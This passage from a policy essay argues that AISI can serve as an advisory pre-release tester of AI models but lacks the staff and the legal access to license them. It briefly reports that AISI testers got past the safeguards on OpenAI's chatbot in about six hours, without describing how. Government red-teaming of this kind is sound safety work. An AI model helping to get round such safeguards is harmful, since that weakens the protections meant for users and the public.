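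This is a strong case for keeping AISI as it is, but it doesn't show that AISI could also issue licenses. An adviser succeeds by finding one serious flaw, and AISI's testers needed only about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's chatbot. A licensing agency has to decide whether a model is safe enough, including in situations that nobody has tested. It must examine the developer's whole argument, answer every application, explain its decisions and defend them in court. It must then check whether the developer keeps its promises.

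Access based on trust is less reliable than a legal right to it, as the 17 days without new models showed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, so they want it to do more than test models before release. A regulator that lost access would be unable to do its main job.

Governments can reasonably begin with advisory testing, since a team that has tested 30 models will know much better how to design a licensing review. But they would have to enlarge the team before asking it to carry out those reviews. If each review took 45,000 hours, AISI's 100 technical staff could finish about three a year, even if they stopped all their research.
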